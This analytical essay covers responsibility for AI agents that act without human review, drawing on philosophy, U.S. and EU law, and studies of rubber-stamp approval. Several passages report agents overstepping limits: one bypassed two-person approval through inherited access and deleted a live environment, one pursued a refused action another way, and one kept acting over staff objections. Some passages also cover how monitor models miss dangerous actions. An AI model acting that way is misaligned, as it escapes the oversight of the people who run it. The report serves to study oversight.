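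He concedes that there could be real gaps if people lost control of advanced robots and couldn't switch them off, and his clearest example is a robot that appears on a battlefield out of thin air. He also says that when engineers and officers have put a robot on the battlefield, there should be no doubt that they bear significant responsibility. The first remark suggests a gap in case 2, because nobody can stop the agent, while the second suggests that the company is responsible, because it deliberately put the agent to work. The company's position seems closer to that of the officers, because it launched the agent without any means of stopping it rather than losing control later through misfortune.

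Nyholm suggests working out who is most responsible by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. In case 2 nobody supervises the run or can stop it, but the manager started it and the agent follows the company's preferences. The database engineers are best placed to see what it does, and the model's developer probably knows most about how it works. So the questions can still be answered without review, but the answers point to different people. Nyholm recognises this difficulty with a car whose owner chooses the destination while the manufacturer decides how the car drives there, but he doesn't try to resolve it.

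### The agent as an instrument

Some philosophers accept that these machines act under supervision but deny that people collaborate with them. Two friends who go for a walk together each intend that they walk together, whereas two strangers may walk side by side to the station without sharing a plan. The deletion agent can delete accounts for the company without intending that the two of them tidy the database together. On this view, the company uses the agent as an instrument, even though it is also a simple kind of agent.

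A guard dog is both of these things too, and people have fairly settled views about responsibility for dogs. A trainer should train the dog properly and warn the buyer about its temper, and the owner should keep it away from passers-by. Taking out a dog with a one-in-twenty chance of biting someone seems just as bad as using a machine with the same chance of causing the same injury.

The instrument view handles the loss of review better than Nyholm's view because it bases responsibility on the care people take in choosing and using the instrument. A man who lets his guard dog loose where it can't hear him call is more to blame for a bite than one who keeps it close. He could hardly defend himself by saying the dog acted independently. But the philosophers who hold this view assume, in arguing for it, that someone supervises the machine. They would need to say more about an agent that works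 alone for months and changes its methods.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) objects that we usually hold a machine's operator responsible, but an autonomous system may have no human operator. Nobody is operating the agent in case 2 when it deletes the accounts. But a poacher who sets a trap is responsible for what it catches, even though he isn't there when it closes. The objection would be stronger if the agent had kept running after the company closed, since there might then be nobody left to hold responsible.

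Treating the agent as the responsible party would not fill the gap. An opinion article in Undark (2026) points out that an agent can produce reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage, and that people may be tempted to let it answer in their place. An article on AIhub similarly argues that describing a machine's functional independence as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility. The company would be deflecting responsibility if it told the 200 customers only that "our AI agent has unfortunately deleted your account". The message is true, but it does not tell them who gave the agent the tool or why there is no copy.

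### Tracing the loss to the launch

On a fourth view, responsibility for an outcome can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a cyclist by the time he sees her, but we don't excuse him, because he chose to drink and drive. We can likewise trace the 200 deletions to the manager's decision to launch the agent with no reviewer and no backup.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a recent paper, similarly attributes responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation, and holds that humans remain responsible. Its examples include Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish legend, artificial servants whose makers had not thought hard enough about what they wanted. These stories illustrate the claim well but are weak evidence for it, because the storytellers decided what would go wrong.

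The comparison with the drunk driver may seem unfair to the manager. Everyone knows that drunk drivers hit people, but he may not have known about the login field. If the app team had told him, he was reckless. If he could have found out by comparing logins with payments, he was careless. But suppose he compared them, found nothing wrong, and launched the agent that evening. An hour before the run, a server fault that he could not reasonably have foreseen overwrote 200 login dates.

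He could have foreseen, however, that the agent would probably delete some accounts wrongly for one reason or another, because few processes handle 40,000 records without a mistake. One of the best reasons to have a backup is that it protects against mistakes nobody has thought of, so a manager who does without one can't excuse himself by saying that nobody had thought of this mistake.

The agent deleted the accounts by mistake because of a fault the manager could not have foreseen, so the manager isn't to blame for the deletion. But its permanence is his doing, because he had arranged for no backup. With one, the customers would have lost only an afternoon. He is to blame for the permanent loss if he could have kept a backup at reasonable cost.

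We cannot always trace a loss to someone who is to blame. A backup cannot undo a message that someone has already read, so for some tasks the manager can only arrange a check beforehand or decide not to use an agent. If the task was worth doing, the risk was small and he took every reasonable precaution, the loss may simply be an accident. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes an argument by the philosopher Daniel Tigard that even an accident like this would leave no responsibility gap. If we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

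Tigard may be right about blame, and the customers may be wrong to demand that the company punish someone, but they can still reasonably expect an explanation. Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* in 2024 that people can owe an explanation without being at fault. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. If the driver said that it had nothing to do with him, we would think him callous. Kiener holds that the parents are entitled to ask what happened and what care the driver took, and that the driver has to answer. In general, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The manager who took every precaution would still owe the 200 customers an account of what he did.

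Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we think about the driver, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, another philosopher, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. But there is usually more to ask about when an agent works without review than there was in the lorry driver's case. If someone judged that nobody needed to check the agent's work, Shoemaker too could expect that person to defend the judgment.

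### The manager who thought he had a backup

Tracing works less well when the principal did not know that review was missing. Suppose the cloud provider had promised to keep deleted data for 48 hours but did not. The manager never decided to run the agent without a way to recover deleted data, so nobody can trace the loss to such a decision. The loss traces more plausibly to the provider's broken promise.

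His ignorance doesn't always excuse him, though. If he could have tested the backup in an hour and never did, he is partly responsible for not knowing. If he tested it last month and it worked, he is probably not to blame, although Kiener would still expect him to explain himself to the customers. Similarly, people can be responsible for power they accidentally left available to an agent. How much Jer Crane has to answer for at PocketOS depends mainly on whether he should have checked what his company's token could do, not on whether the agent had final authority.

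Managers may be less inclined to plead ignorance when things go well. If the manager tells his board that he has cleared 39,800 dormant accounts, he attributes that result to his decision to launch the agent. He can hardly add that the other 200 had nothing to do with him. He may deserve more credit than blame, or less. Nyholm (2025) argues that people have different incentives regarding praise and blame for what AI does, and that the conditions for deserving each also differ. But the manager has admitted that the launch was his contribution to the outcome.

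### When nobody shares a plan

So far a single company has run the whole process. It can settle many questions of responsibility through its management structure, as armies do. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argued against Sparrow that the military chain of command provides a way to allocate responsibility for autonomous weapons.

Three organisations might instead share the work. A software firm supplies the login system, and one of its updates stops recording logins from the app. A marketing agency's agent uses the login dates to label customers as "dormant", so that the agency can stop sending them newsletters. A storage company's agent deletes any account with that label and keeps no copy. Nobody at the agency checks the labels, because for the agency a wrong label means, at worst, a missed newsletter. Nobody at the storage company checks them either,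 because everyone there assumes the agency has. The storage company's agent then deletes the accounts of 200 active customers.

These three organisations share no plan or manager. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes diffuse in this way when agents trigger one another, and leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organisation that deployed it should be held responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that even one agent may act on instructions from several sources, such as its standing instructions, a user's request and the output of other agents.

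This may not be a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap is either the old problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm, or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. The example of the three organisations supports him, because it would be just as hard to decide whom to blame if clerks who followed the labels by rote had replaced both agents. But the agents make it easier to set up such a chain without noticing, because no clerk is there to ask why a customer who called yesterday is on the list.

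Neither the false labels nor the missing copies alone would have lost the customers their records. Kiener discusses a car that skids because its software speeds it up at a gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the acceleration nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. He holds that the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger duty to explain it than the other. He rejects the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie, with each person's share shrinking as more people are involved.

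On this account, the software firm, the agency and the storage company all have to answer to the customers. The customers should probably start with the storage company. The other two made mistakes that someone could still have corrected, and the storage company made them permanent by acting on a label it had neither produced nor checked. If the agency had assured the storage company in writing that the labels were safe to use for deletions, the agency would have more to explain.

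Kiener thinks that AI usually leaves too many people responsible, not too few. It may be impractical to hold all of them to account and arbitrary to pick only some. He suggests that one of them can ease the problem by openly taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes settling more of this before deployment by having every party document its obligations, and the limits on when it can intervene, for those who depend on its work. If the agency had written that nobody checks its labels and that they are fit only for mailing lists, the storage company could no longer say that it had relied on the agency. It would have had to check the labels, keep copies of the accounts it deleted, or admit that it was permanently deleting accounts based on labels that nobody had checked.

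## How does the law attribute decisions that nobody reviewed?

If the customers who lost their accounts sue, a court has to decide who pays them, even though philosophers disagree about whether the case leaves a responsibility gap. In most business dealings, courts and legislatures hold the principal to a decision whether or not anyone reviewed it. For some decisions, mostly ones that affect people's rights, they require that a person be able to intervene. A principal who makes intervention impossible breaks the law even if the decision was correct.

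### Patent judges with the last word

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) is probably the closest American law has come to ruling on discretion as final authority. In 2015 Arthrex, which makes devices for orthopaedic surgery, patented one that reattaches soft tissue to bone without a knot. It accused a competitor, Smith & Nephew, of infringing the patent, and Smith & Nephew then asked the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider it. Three administrative patent judges found the patent invalid because an earlier patent application had already disclosed the invention.

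Arthrex appealed, arguing in part that the judges' appointments were unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President appoints the government's principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges, who numbered more than 200. Arthrex said they were too powerful to be inferior officers because nobody above them in the executive branch could change their decisions. The office's Director, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, could not rehear a case alone because Congress had reserved rehearings for the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, on which the judges sat.

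The Court held, by five votes to four, that this unreviewable authority was incompatible with an inferior office. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that the Director set the judges' pay, wrote their procedures, chose who would hear each case and decided whether to reopen a patent at all. But once a panel had ruled and any appeal was over, the Director had to issue a certificate cancelling the patent, whatever he thought of the ruling. Roberts concluded that the chain of command ran from the judges to the Director.

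Roberts's main argument was about accountability. If the Director cannot change a ruling, he can disclaim responsibility for it, and so can the President, who answers to the voters for what the Director does. The government replied that the Director could get the result he wanted indirectly, by picking judges who shared his views, calling off a proceeding before the panel ruled, or packing the panel that would decide on a rehearing. Roberts thought these methods made matters worse, because the Director could influence a ruling without putting his name to it. The Director could also stop assigning cases to a judge who had ruled badly, but Roberts thought this didn't help, since the bad ruling would stand. The company in case 2 is in the same position when it takes away the agent's deletion tool the morning after a mistake.

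Arthrex could appeal the patent judges' ruling to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, which decides for itself how patent law applies but defers to the judges on the facts. Roberts held that this appeal could not replace review within the executive branch, because the judges were exercising executive power and someone in that branch had to answer for it. A ruling could therefore be open to review by a court and still be final as far as the Director was concerned. A company might reason the same way about its customers' right to sue. A lawsuit may compensate them for a bad decision, but it does not put any manager in charge of the decision.

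### Was the existing supervision enough?

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the Director already had enough control because he made the policy that the judges applied to particular patents. Breyer also thought Congress had good reasons to keep the Director from reviewing individual decisions, since patent questions are technical and a political appointee might favour the well connected.

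Companies sometimes have similar reasons not to have a reviewer. One might give an agent the final say on expense claims so that senior managers cannot approve their own. Roberts's question would still arise, because someone has to answer for a claim that the agent wrongly refuses. But the company could make someone responsible for the system without letting that person change individual results, which Congress could not do under the majority's reading of the Constitution.

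Justice Thomas (2021) wrote the main dissent in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.*, and Breyer's group joined most of it. He pointed out that the patent judges ranked below two Senate-confirmed officers, and that the Director could already convene a panel that included himself to reconsider a ruling. He also doubted that anyone could apply the majority's rule elsewhere. He asked whether a prosecutor may offer a plea deal without a principal officer's approval, and whether an FBI agent may shoot a suspect in an emergency. The shooting is especially awkward for a theory that relies on later review, because no superior can reverse it. Roberts answered only that the Court was not addressing supervision outside adjudication, and that many decisions by inferior officers do not bind the executive branch.

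### The Court adds a reviewer

As a remedy for the violation, Arthrex wanted the Court to strike down the whole system for reconsidering patents. The Federal Circuit had made the judges easier to fire, but the Supreme Court thought this did not fit the problem. Roberts's solution was to stop enforcing the limit on rehearings against the Director, so that the Director could review a ruling and replace it with his own. According to SCOTUSblog's *Justices Scale Back “Unreviewable Authority” of Administrative Patent Judges* (2021), seven justices supported this remedy, including Breyer's group, who saw no violation but agreed that the remedy fit the one the majority had found.

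The remedy left the standards for patents unchanged. An invention still had to be new and not obvious, and the same judges, appointed by the same Secretary, still decided whether it was. The Court had in effect moved the judges from case 2 to case 1. Before the remedy, they had a detailed standard and lacked only a superior who could correct them. *Arthrex* therefore differs from *Heckler v. Chaney*, where the Court declined to review a decision because it had no standard to apply.

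The U.S. Supreme Court added that the Director need not review every ruling, as long as he has the discretion to do so. If he leaves a bad ruling in place, he has to defend that choice, even though three other people wrote the ruling.

The new reviewer did not change the outcome for Arthrex. According to *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc*, the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary of the later litigation, the posts of Director and Deputy Director were both vacant when the case went back, and the Commissioner for Patents, who was standing in, refused to rehear it. Arthrex complained that it "never got the remedy the Supreme Court ordered" because no Senate-confirmed officer had considered its request, but the Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew*. Review by the Director has nevertheless become routine. The USPTO's running list, *Status of Director Review requests*,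 was still growing in June 2026 and includes reviews that the Director began without a request from either side.

*Arthrex* does not define a company's legal duties, because it interprets a constitutional clause about public officers, and a deletion agent holds no office. The Court ruled as it did because executive power must remain answerable to voters, and a private company is not answerable to them in that way. Even within government, the ruling's reach is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021) leaves open whether it would extend to the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, which takes the agency's final action on some benefit claims. Only Roberts's reasoning about a superior who can influence a decision but cannot change it carries over to AI agents, and there it must be persuasive without the Constitution's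 authority.

### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law takes almost the opposite approach. Suppose the company also lets its agent buy data storage, and the agent accepts an offer from a storage firm's agent without anyone at either business reading the terms. The two businesses can still have a contract under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

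The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. Under section 14, as enacted in Minnesota and reproduced in the Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when she clicks a button that she has reason to know will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

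The drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. They wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine that a person had programmed or put to work. When a car maker's computer orders parts because stock is low, the order is the car maker's, just as it would be if an authorised employee had placed it.

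They also foresaw that the comparison with a tool might not always fit. In 1999 they wrote that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" with that in mind. Although a modern AI agent does more than reorder parts at a preset level, the rule does not really depend on how simple the machine is. A seller cannot see whether anyone at the other company has read an order, and automated trade would be difficult if buyers could cancel any order by proving that no one had.

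### Mistakes with no chance to correct them

Section 10 of the same act does protect some people who make a mistake when dealing with an agent. Suppose a customer buying storage from a seller's agent types 11 instead of 1, and the agent takes the order without showing her a summary or letting her change it. She can avoid the effect of the mistake if she promptly tells the seller once she learns of it, follows reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything she received, and has not used or benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this protection in its terms of sale.

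A seller can easily prevent such cancellations by showing the customer her order and asking her to confirm it. The customer then loses the special protection, though she may still have a claim under the general law of mistake. The act gives sellers a good reason to build a checkpoint, although it does not require one.

The protection covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It would not help the company in the storage example if its agent ordered 1,000 units when the company needed 100, because the company is not an individual and the error was its agent's. The same wording would exclude a consumer whose shopping agent misread her request, because she made no error in dealing with the seller's agent. Both would have to rely on their contracts and the law of mistake, which usually gives less relief to a party whose own carelessness caused the problem.

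Businesses can protect themselves in advance by agreeing on a procedure for detecting errors, such as confirming large orders. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Suppose the storage firm had agreed to confirm any order above 500 units, and the company had followed the procedure. If the firm shipped 1,000 units without asking, the company could refuse to be held to the order.

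### Accepting what the agent did

If an AI agent goes beyond the job a company gave it, the company may get to choose whether to accept the result. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can ratify an act that someone did on its behalf without authority, and the act then has the same effect as if it had been authorised from the start. The principal can ratify by saying so or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies consent, but it must accept the whole transaction.

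A principal can generally escape a ratification if it did not know the material facts when it accepted the act. Suppose the company told its agent to buy storage only by the month, but the agent signed a three-year contract. If the managers keep using the storage after reading the contract, they have probably ratified it. If they keep using the storage because they believe they have a monthly plan, they have not, since the contract's length is a material fact.

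Never looking at what its agent does would be a poor way for a company to protect itself. Managers who accept a deal knowing that they don't know its terms may have taken the risk of what it contains. The seller may also not need ratification. If the company had led the seller to believe that the agent could sign long contracts, a court might well apply the ordinary rule of apparent authority, which would bind a principal whose human agent had signed one.

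These rules may not apply to software at all. The Restatement's 2006 commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. That can leave a company worse off. When a clerk exceeds her authority and the seller had no reason to believe she was authorized, the company can refuse the contract. A tool has no authority to exceed, so a court that took the commentary literally might hold the company to any contract its software made. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not require that result. It leaves the effect of an electronic record to the circumstances and to other law, so a court could apply the limits on a clerk's authority to software, especially if the seller knew that the AI agent was allowed to buy only by the month.

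Refusing to ratify works only for acts whose effects depend on the law. It may free the company from paying three years' rent for storage, but it cannot restore deleted payroll records.

### "The AI did it by itself"

When the harm is a lost account rather than an unwanted contract, the injured customer will usually rely on negligence law. The company might then argue that its agent acted independently. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out that defence in California. Governor Newsom approved the bill in October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

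California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. This covers most of the parties in the deletion example, from the model's developer to the company that ran the agent. The section makes no exception for defendants whose employees reviewed the agent's work or for those who could not have reviewed it.

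The section does not make all these defendants liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that existing law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and that a customer suing for negligence still has to prove the defendant failed to take such care. Defendants may also offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The company could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the server fault that overwrote the login dates, but it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the accounts autonomously.

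Those two arguments may be hard to separate in court. A company whose agent did something bizarre will want to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, perhaps because the agent chose its own method. A judge would have to allow evidence that the act was unforeseeable without letting the company use it as the forbidden defence. The customer could reply that some mistake was foreseeable and that the company had no way to catch it. The lack of review would then be evidence of carelessness, but not proof, since a careful company might reasonably let an agent delete temporary files unsupervised.

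### Decisions about people in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

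In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to work out which of two companies had made such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no useful answer, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would deny having decided anything.

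The judgment is relevant to the three organisations that lost 200 accounts between them. If the customers were European, the marketing agency's "dormant" labels might count as decisions under Article 22, even though the storage company did the deleting. The comparison isn't exact, because lenders asked SCHUFA for scores to decide on loans, whereas the agency made its labels for a mailing list. Still, the agency could not be sure that the storage company's role would protect it from responsibility.

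Article 22 could also apply to the original deletion agent. If deleting an account ends a customer's contract, the decision has a legal effect, and in case 2 no person takes part in it. The company might rely on one of the exceptions, but it would then usually have to let the customer contest the deletion, and a successful challenge would help her little without a surviving copy. Article 32 of the GDPR is more directly useful here. It lists the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident among the security measures that companies should take where appropriate. A company that keeps no backups may therefore be breaking the law regardless of who or what made the decision.

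In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The article currently describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new wording would instead set out when companies may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use, but the customer would keep her right to have a person intervene afterwards.

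### A person who can stop the agent

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, these people must be able to understand a system's limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article does not require anyone to approve each result, except for certain kinds of biometric identification. Like the Supreme Court in *Arthrex*, the EU's legislators mostly wanted someone to have the power to intervene.

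The requirements for that power depend on whether an action can be undone. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant, an employee can reverse the decision the next day, provided the job is still open. If an agent sends her medical details to an outside company, nobody can reverse that, so the employee must be able to override or stop the agent before it sends them. A stop button would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds. It is hard to see how a company could meet Article 14 without a checkpoint for actions that are fast and irreversible.

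In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that the article demands effective oversight during use, so a company cannot comply merely by designing a system that someone could in theory oversee. On their reading, the company needs software that sends every proposed action to a set level of oversight and records whom it notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its behaviour may drift in ways its provider cannot trace, because nobody could then show that the oversight still worked.

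This reading may prove too demanding. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which could justify less record-keeping for an agent's minor steps. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The Digital Omnibus package proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which the Act had scheduled for August 2026. But Nannini and colleagues' basic point about oversight during use is sound, since a company has no basis for saying that someone can stop its agent if it never checks.

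Article 14 also leaves out many irreversible actions, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, agents that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness are high-risk, but a coding agent ordinarily is not, even if it can delete a company's live database. Article 14 therefore requires oversight for the ranking, which an employer can revise in minutes, but not for the deletion, which may be permanent.

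None of these European rules makes the agent responsible when the required person is missing. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority, in its February 2026 guidance on AI agents, said that an agent's autonomy does not displace legal responsibility. Under that guidance, responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent and determines why and how it processes personal data. If an employer's agent rejects applicants without any human involvement, the employer may have broken Article 22, and the rejections are still the employer's decisions.

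## When does human approval count as review?

After losing 200 active accounts, the company in the deletion example might hire an employee to approve the agent's work. At five o'clock each day she gets a message, "40,000 inactive accounts ready for deletion", with a button marked "Approve". She clicks it and goes home, and the agent deletes the accounts at midnight.

The agent still decides which customers lose their records, because the employee who must click to approve the deletions doesn't know which accounts it has chosen. Her approval means that the agent's decision is formally no longer final, but it is a nominal review, one that exists on paper and either does not examine the decision or could not change it. If her managers know that she never looks, they have given the agent final authority over the selection, much as a shop manager gives a clerk final authority over refunds by never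 checking them.

To review the deletions, she needs evidence that could reveal a mistake and the time and competence to use it. She also has to judge independently of the agent and be able to stop a deletion before it happens.

### Evidence that could reveal a mistake

The message gives her a total but no individual accounts to question. Even with a full list, she would need information besides the faulty login date, such as each customer's latest payment.

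People who approve agents' commands often lack useful evidence too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. These requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in the script.

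A better display can help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found agents' errors faster, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, with a redesigned view of the agent's work. That would be useful to someone with a long list to review, though they would not necessarily find more errors.

### Time and competence

Checking 40,000 accounts at ten seconds each would take the employee 111 hours, but she doesn't have to check them all. If 200 of them are active, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and she could check 600 in 100 minutes. A single active account would be reason enough to hold the whole batch. If the company allows her only five minutes, she can check 30 accounts, and her chance of finding an active one falls to 14%.

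She also has to recognise a mistake, which can be hard even for people with relevant training. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

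In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often too general to find the defect. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

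The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and some were much harder to find than others, so the percentages would probably be different in ordinary work. But doctors have had similar trouble. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

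### Judging independently of the agent

Suppose the employee asks the agent whether it is sure about the accounts, and it replies that it has checked every login date again. If it read the same faulty field both times, its reply gives her no new evidence. Some participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly asked the coding agent to check its own code.

Passing tests can create a similar false assurance. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves a lot of reading, but the agent may have written both the code and the tests, and may have misunderstood the task the same way both times.

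An agent can also take the reviewer's place. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon, in which the company's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and could bypass the rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

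An AI model can also be a somewhat independent reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In an early test, the checker still approved 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

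### Being able to refuse in time

The employee's approval counts as review only if her refusal would have made a difference. Suppose she rejects the list, and the agent instead moves the accounts to an archive that another program empties every night. The agent has obeyed her by not using the deletion tool, but the customers still lose their records. Similarly, a software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but it carried on another way, so it was unclear whether the agent still respected the limit.

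Sometimes an agent continues even though staff object. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that an Australian telecommunications company's agent kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while employees tried to stop it. It also describes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. No approval step came before the export, and the firm's system logged it only after the data had gone. Anyone who signed off that log entry would have been approving an export that had already happened.

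### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. The company had earlier reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan just to get a better one.

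Another part of Anthropic's study provides better evidence. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

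Anthropic was about to make the checker the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment with no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. But even if people protecting their own work were four times as likely to refuse, they would still approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

More experience with agents does not seem to solve the problem, since experienced Claude Code users more often let it run without asking for permission than new users do. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that people who keep approving requests may be tired or in a hurry, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

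People without a software background also approve actions that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one such action was permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Of the 34 participants who approved or refused each action individually, 12 allowed the deletion. Another group had set general rules beforehand, mostly telling the agent to ask them each time. When the agent asked about the timesheet, 17 of 29 said yes. Participants in every group reported a high level of control.

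One possible reason comes from a 2021 study of AI advice by Buçinca and colleagues. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) summarises it, people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. The study tested ways of making people think before they accept. To do something similar, the company could show its employee ten accounts and ask which she would delete, then show her the agent's choices. She would probably click through a second "Are you sure?" prompt out of habit.

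Seeing a mistake may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when there had been one faultless task in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so the difference is only suggestive.

If an automated checker catches more mistakes than people do, the company might reasonably use one instead of the employee. The checker would then make the final decision instead of the agent, and someone would still have to find out what the checker misses. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, notes that users often have little or no control over such checkers. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

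### What 63 public documents reveal about review

An outsider can seldom tell whether a company's review is real or nominal. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They wanted to know whether a reader could trace an agent's action from the original permission to a possible complaint. They divided this path into seven stages, which the table illustrates with one deleted account.

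| Stage | Question about the deleted account | Documents where this was clear (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | Who let the agent delete accounts, and which ones? | 17 |
| **Action** | Which tool call deleted this account? | 40 |
| **Trace** | What record connects the instruction to the deletion? | 37 |
| **Checkpoint** | Where could someone have stopped it? | 6 |
| **Validation** | Who checked the decision, using what independent evidence? | 4 |
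| **Recovery** | Who can restore the account or make up for its loss? | 2 |
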